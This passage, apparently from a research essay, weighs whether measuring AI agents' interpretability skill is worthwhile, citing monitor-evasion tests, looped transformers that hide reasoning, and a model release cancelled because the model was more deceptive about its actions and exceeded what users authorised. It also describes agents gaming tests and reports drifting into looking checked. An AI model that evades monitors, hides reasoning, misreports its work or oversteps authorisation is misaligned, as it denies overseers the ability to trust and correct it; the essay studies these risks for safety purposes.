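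These results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so they don't show that the safeguards have failed in ordinary use. OpenAI also found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is probably good news, but a model that is harder to monitor could also receive fewer flags because the monitors miss more of its misbehaviour.

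Changes in how companies build models could make the problem worse. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which run information through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning monitorable.

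OpenAI's proposal for safety cases adds to the urgency because it would require evidence before a training run continues. If the chain of thought becomes less reliable as evidence, developers will need another kind by then. Pachocki had already warned, in an essay quoted in Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*, that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

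Developers could also slow down to give interpretability more time. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposed a series of capability thresholds that developers could pass only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards, the first focused on monitorability. As Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) notes, Pachocki had called eight days earlier for developers to agree on the monitoring improvements required before each threshold. Under such an agreement, developers would have to delay capability advances until monitoring had improved enough. This is still only a proposal, and it would depend on competitors joining.

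In the meantime, the gap could help a company choose which model should do its interpretability research. If Sol performed as well as Astra on the relevant tests, the company could use Sol, which is easier to monitor. If Astra were much better, the company would have to decide whether the extra skill justified the risk. Urgency is a reason to develop and test better methods sooner, but it doesn't make an unready agent more reliable.

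### Objections to using the gap

Developers may train their models to do well on interpretability tests. In the invented example, if this training raised the share of unready agents that pass the same test from 10% to 40%, the chance that an agent that passes is ready would fall from 77% to 46%. More generally, Cotton-Barratt suggests that people might be better at designing training that makes a system aligned than at measuring whether it is aligned. Optimising for the best available measure could then produce a worse result than following their best judgement about training.

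The best protection is to keep some tests out of training and replace them regularly. Under OpenAI's guidelines, automated graders similarly shouldn't see a model's chain of thought, because training on it could teach the model to hide things from monitors. Companies would also need to re-estimate how often unready agents pass. An outside evaluator could do this more credibly, since a company that wants to use its agent has a reason to choose an easy test.

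Another objection is that better interpretability may speed up AI capabilities. Kundu's repair experiment is a small example, because Claude's edits to a looping model also made it much better at maths. Cotton-Barratt doesn't consider it a priority to speed up the automation of empirical alignment research, because automating it requires much the same skills as automating capabilities research.

This is a good reason not to train agents just to close the gap. It is a weaker objection to measuring the gap in agents that companies are building anyway, although a published benchmark can become a training target. Researchers could reduce that risk by keeping the tasks private and focusing on skills more specific to safety, such as finding planted backdoors. Some of what they learn will probably still help improve AI capabilities.

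A good score could also make people too confident. Transformer describes how instructions might drift as models train their successors, so that "check your work carefully" becomes "make your work look carefully checked". An interpretability test that rewards convincing reports could miss this change. Even without drift, an agent that passes the harder invented test has a 23% chance of not being ready, and a company that then stopped all human review might not find out.

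Companies can reduce this danger by reporting a test's error rates alongside its scores and keeping other safeguards after an agent passes. OpenAI's several layers of protection and its proposal to record dissent before a training run both follow this logic. But a long list of safeguards can also be falsely reassuring. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi welcomes OpenAI's guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI.

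The hardest objection to answer is that the effort could do more good elsewhere. Cotton-Barratt would put it into conceptual research and better measures of alignment, because without them automated empirical research won't have a worthwhile target. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved towards what it calls pragmatic interpretability, which means working on practical safety problems, measuring progress on them and trying simple methods first. The subtraction Anthropic used on a model that recognised its tests is one such simple method.

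Recent decisions by OpenAI support this view. It uses activation classifiers for monitoring, and when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, it reported behavioural problems. The model was more deceptive about its actions and went beyond what users had authorised. A smaller gap in circuit tracing might not have changed either decision.

Circuit tracing could still be useful where simple methods leave a question open. Suppose a classifier flags a model for deception, but the model's conversations look harmless. The classifier might be responding to fiction about liars, or the model might be hiding something. A causal explanation could help people decide whether to retrain the classifier or stop using the model. Researchers could collect such cases, give them to agents and experts, and count how often the explanation leads to the right decision. If circuit tracing rarely does better than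 a simple probe and a few more behavioural tests, they should spend the money on those instead.
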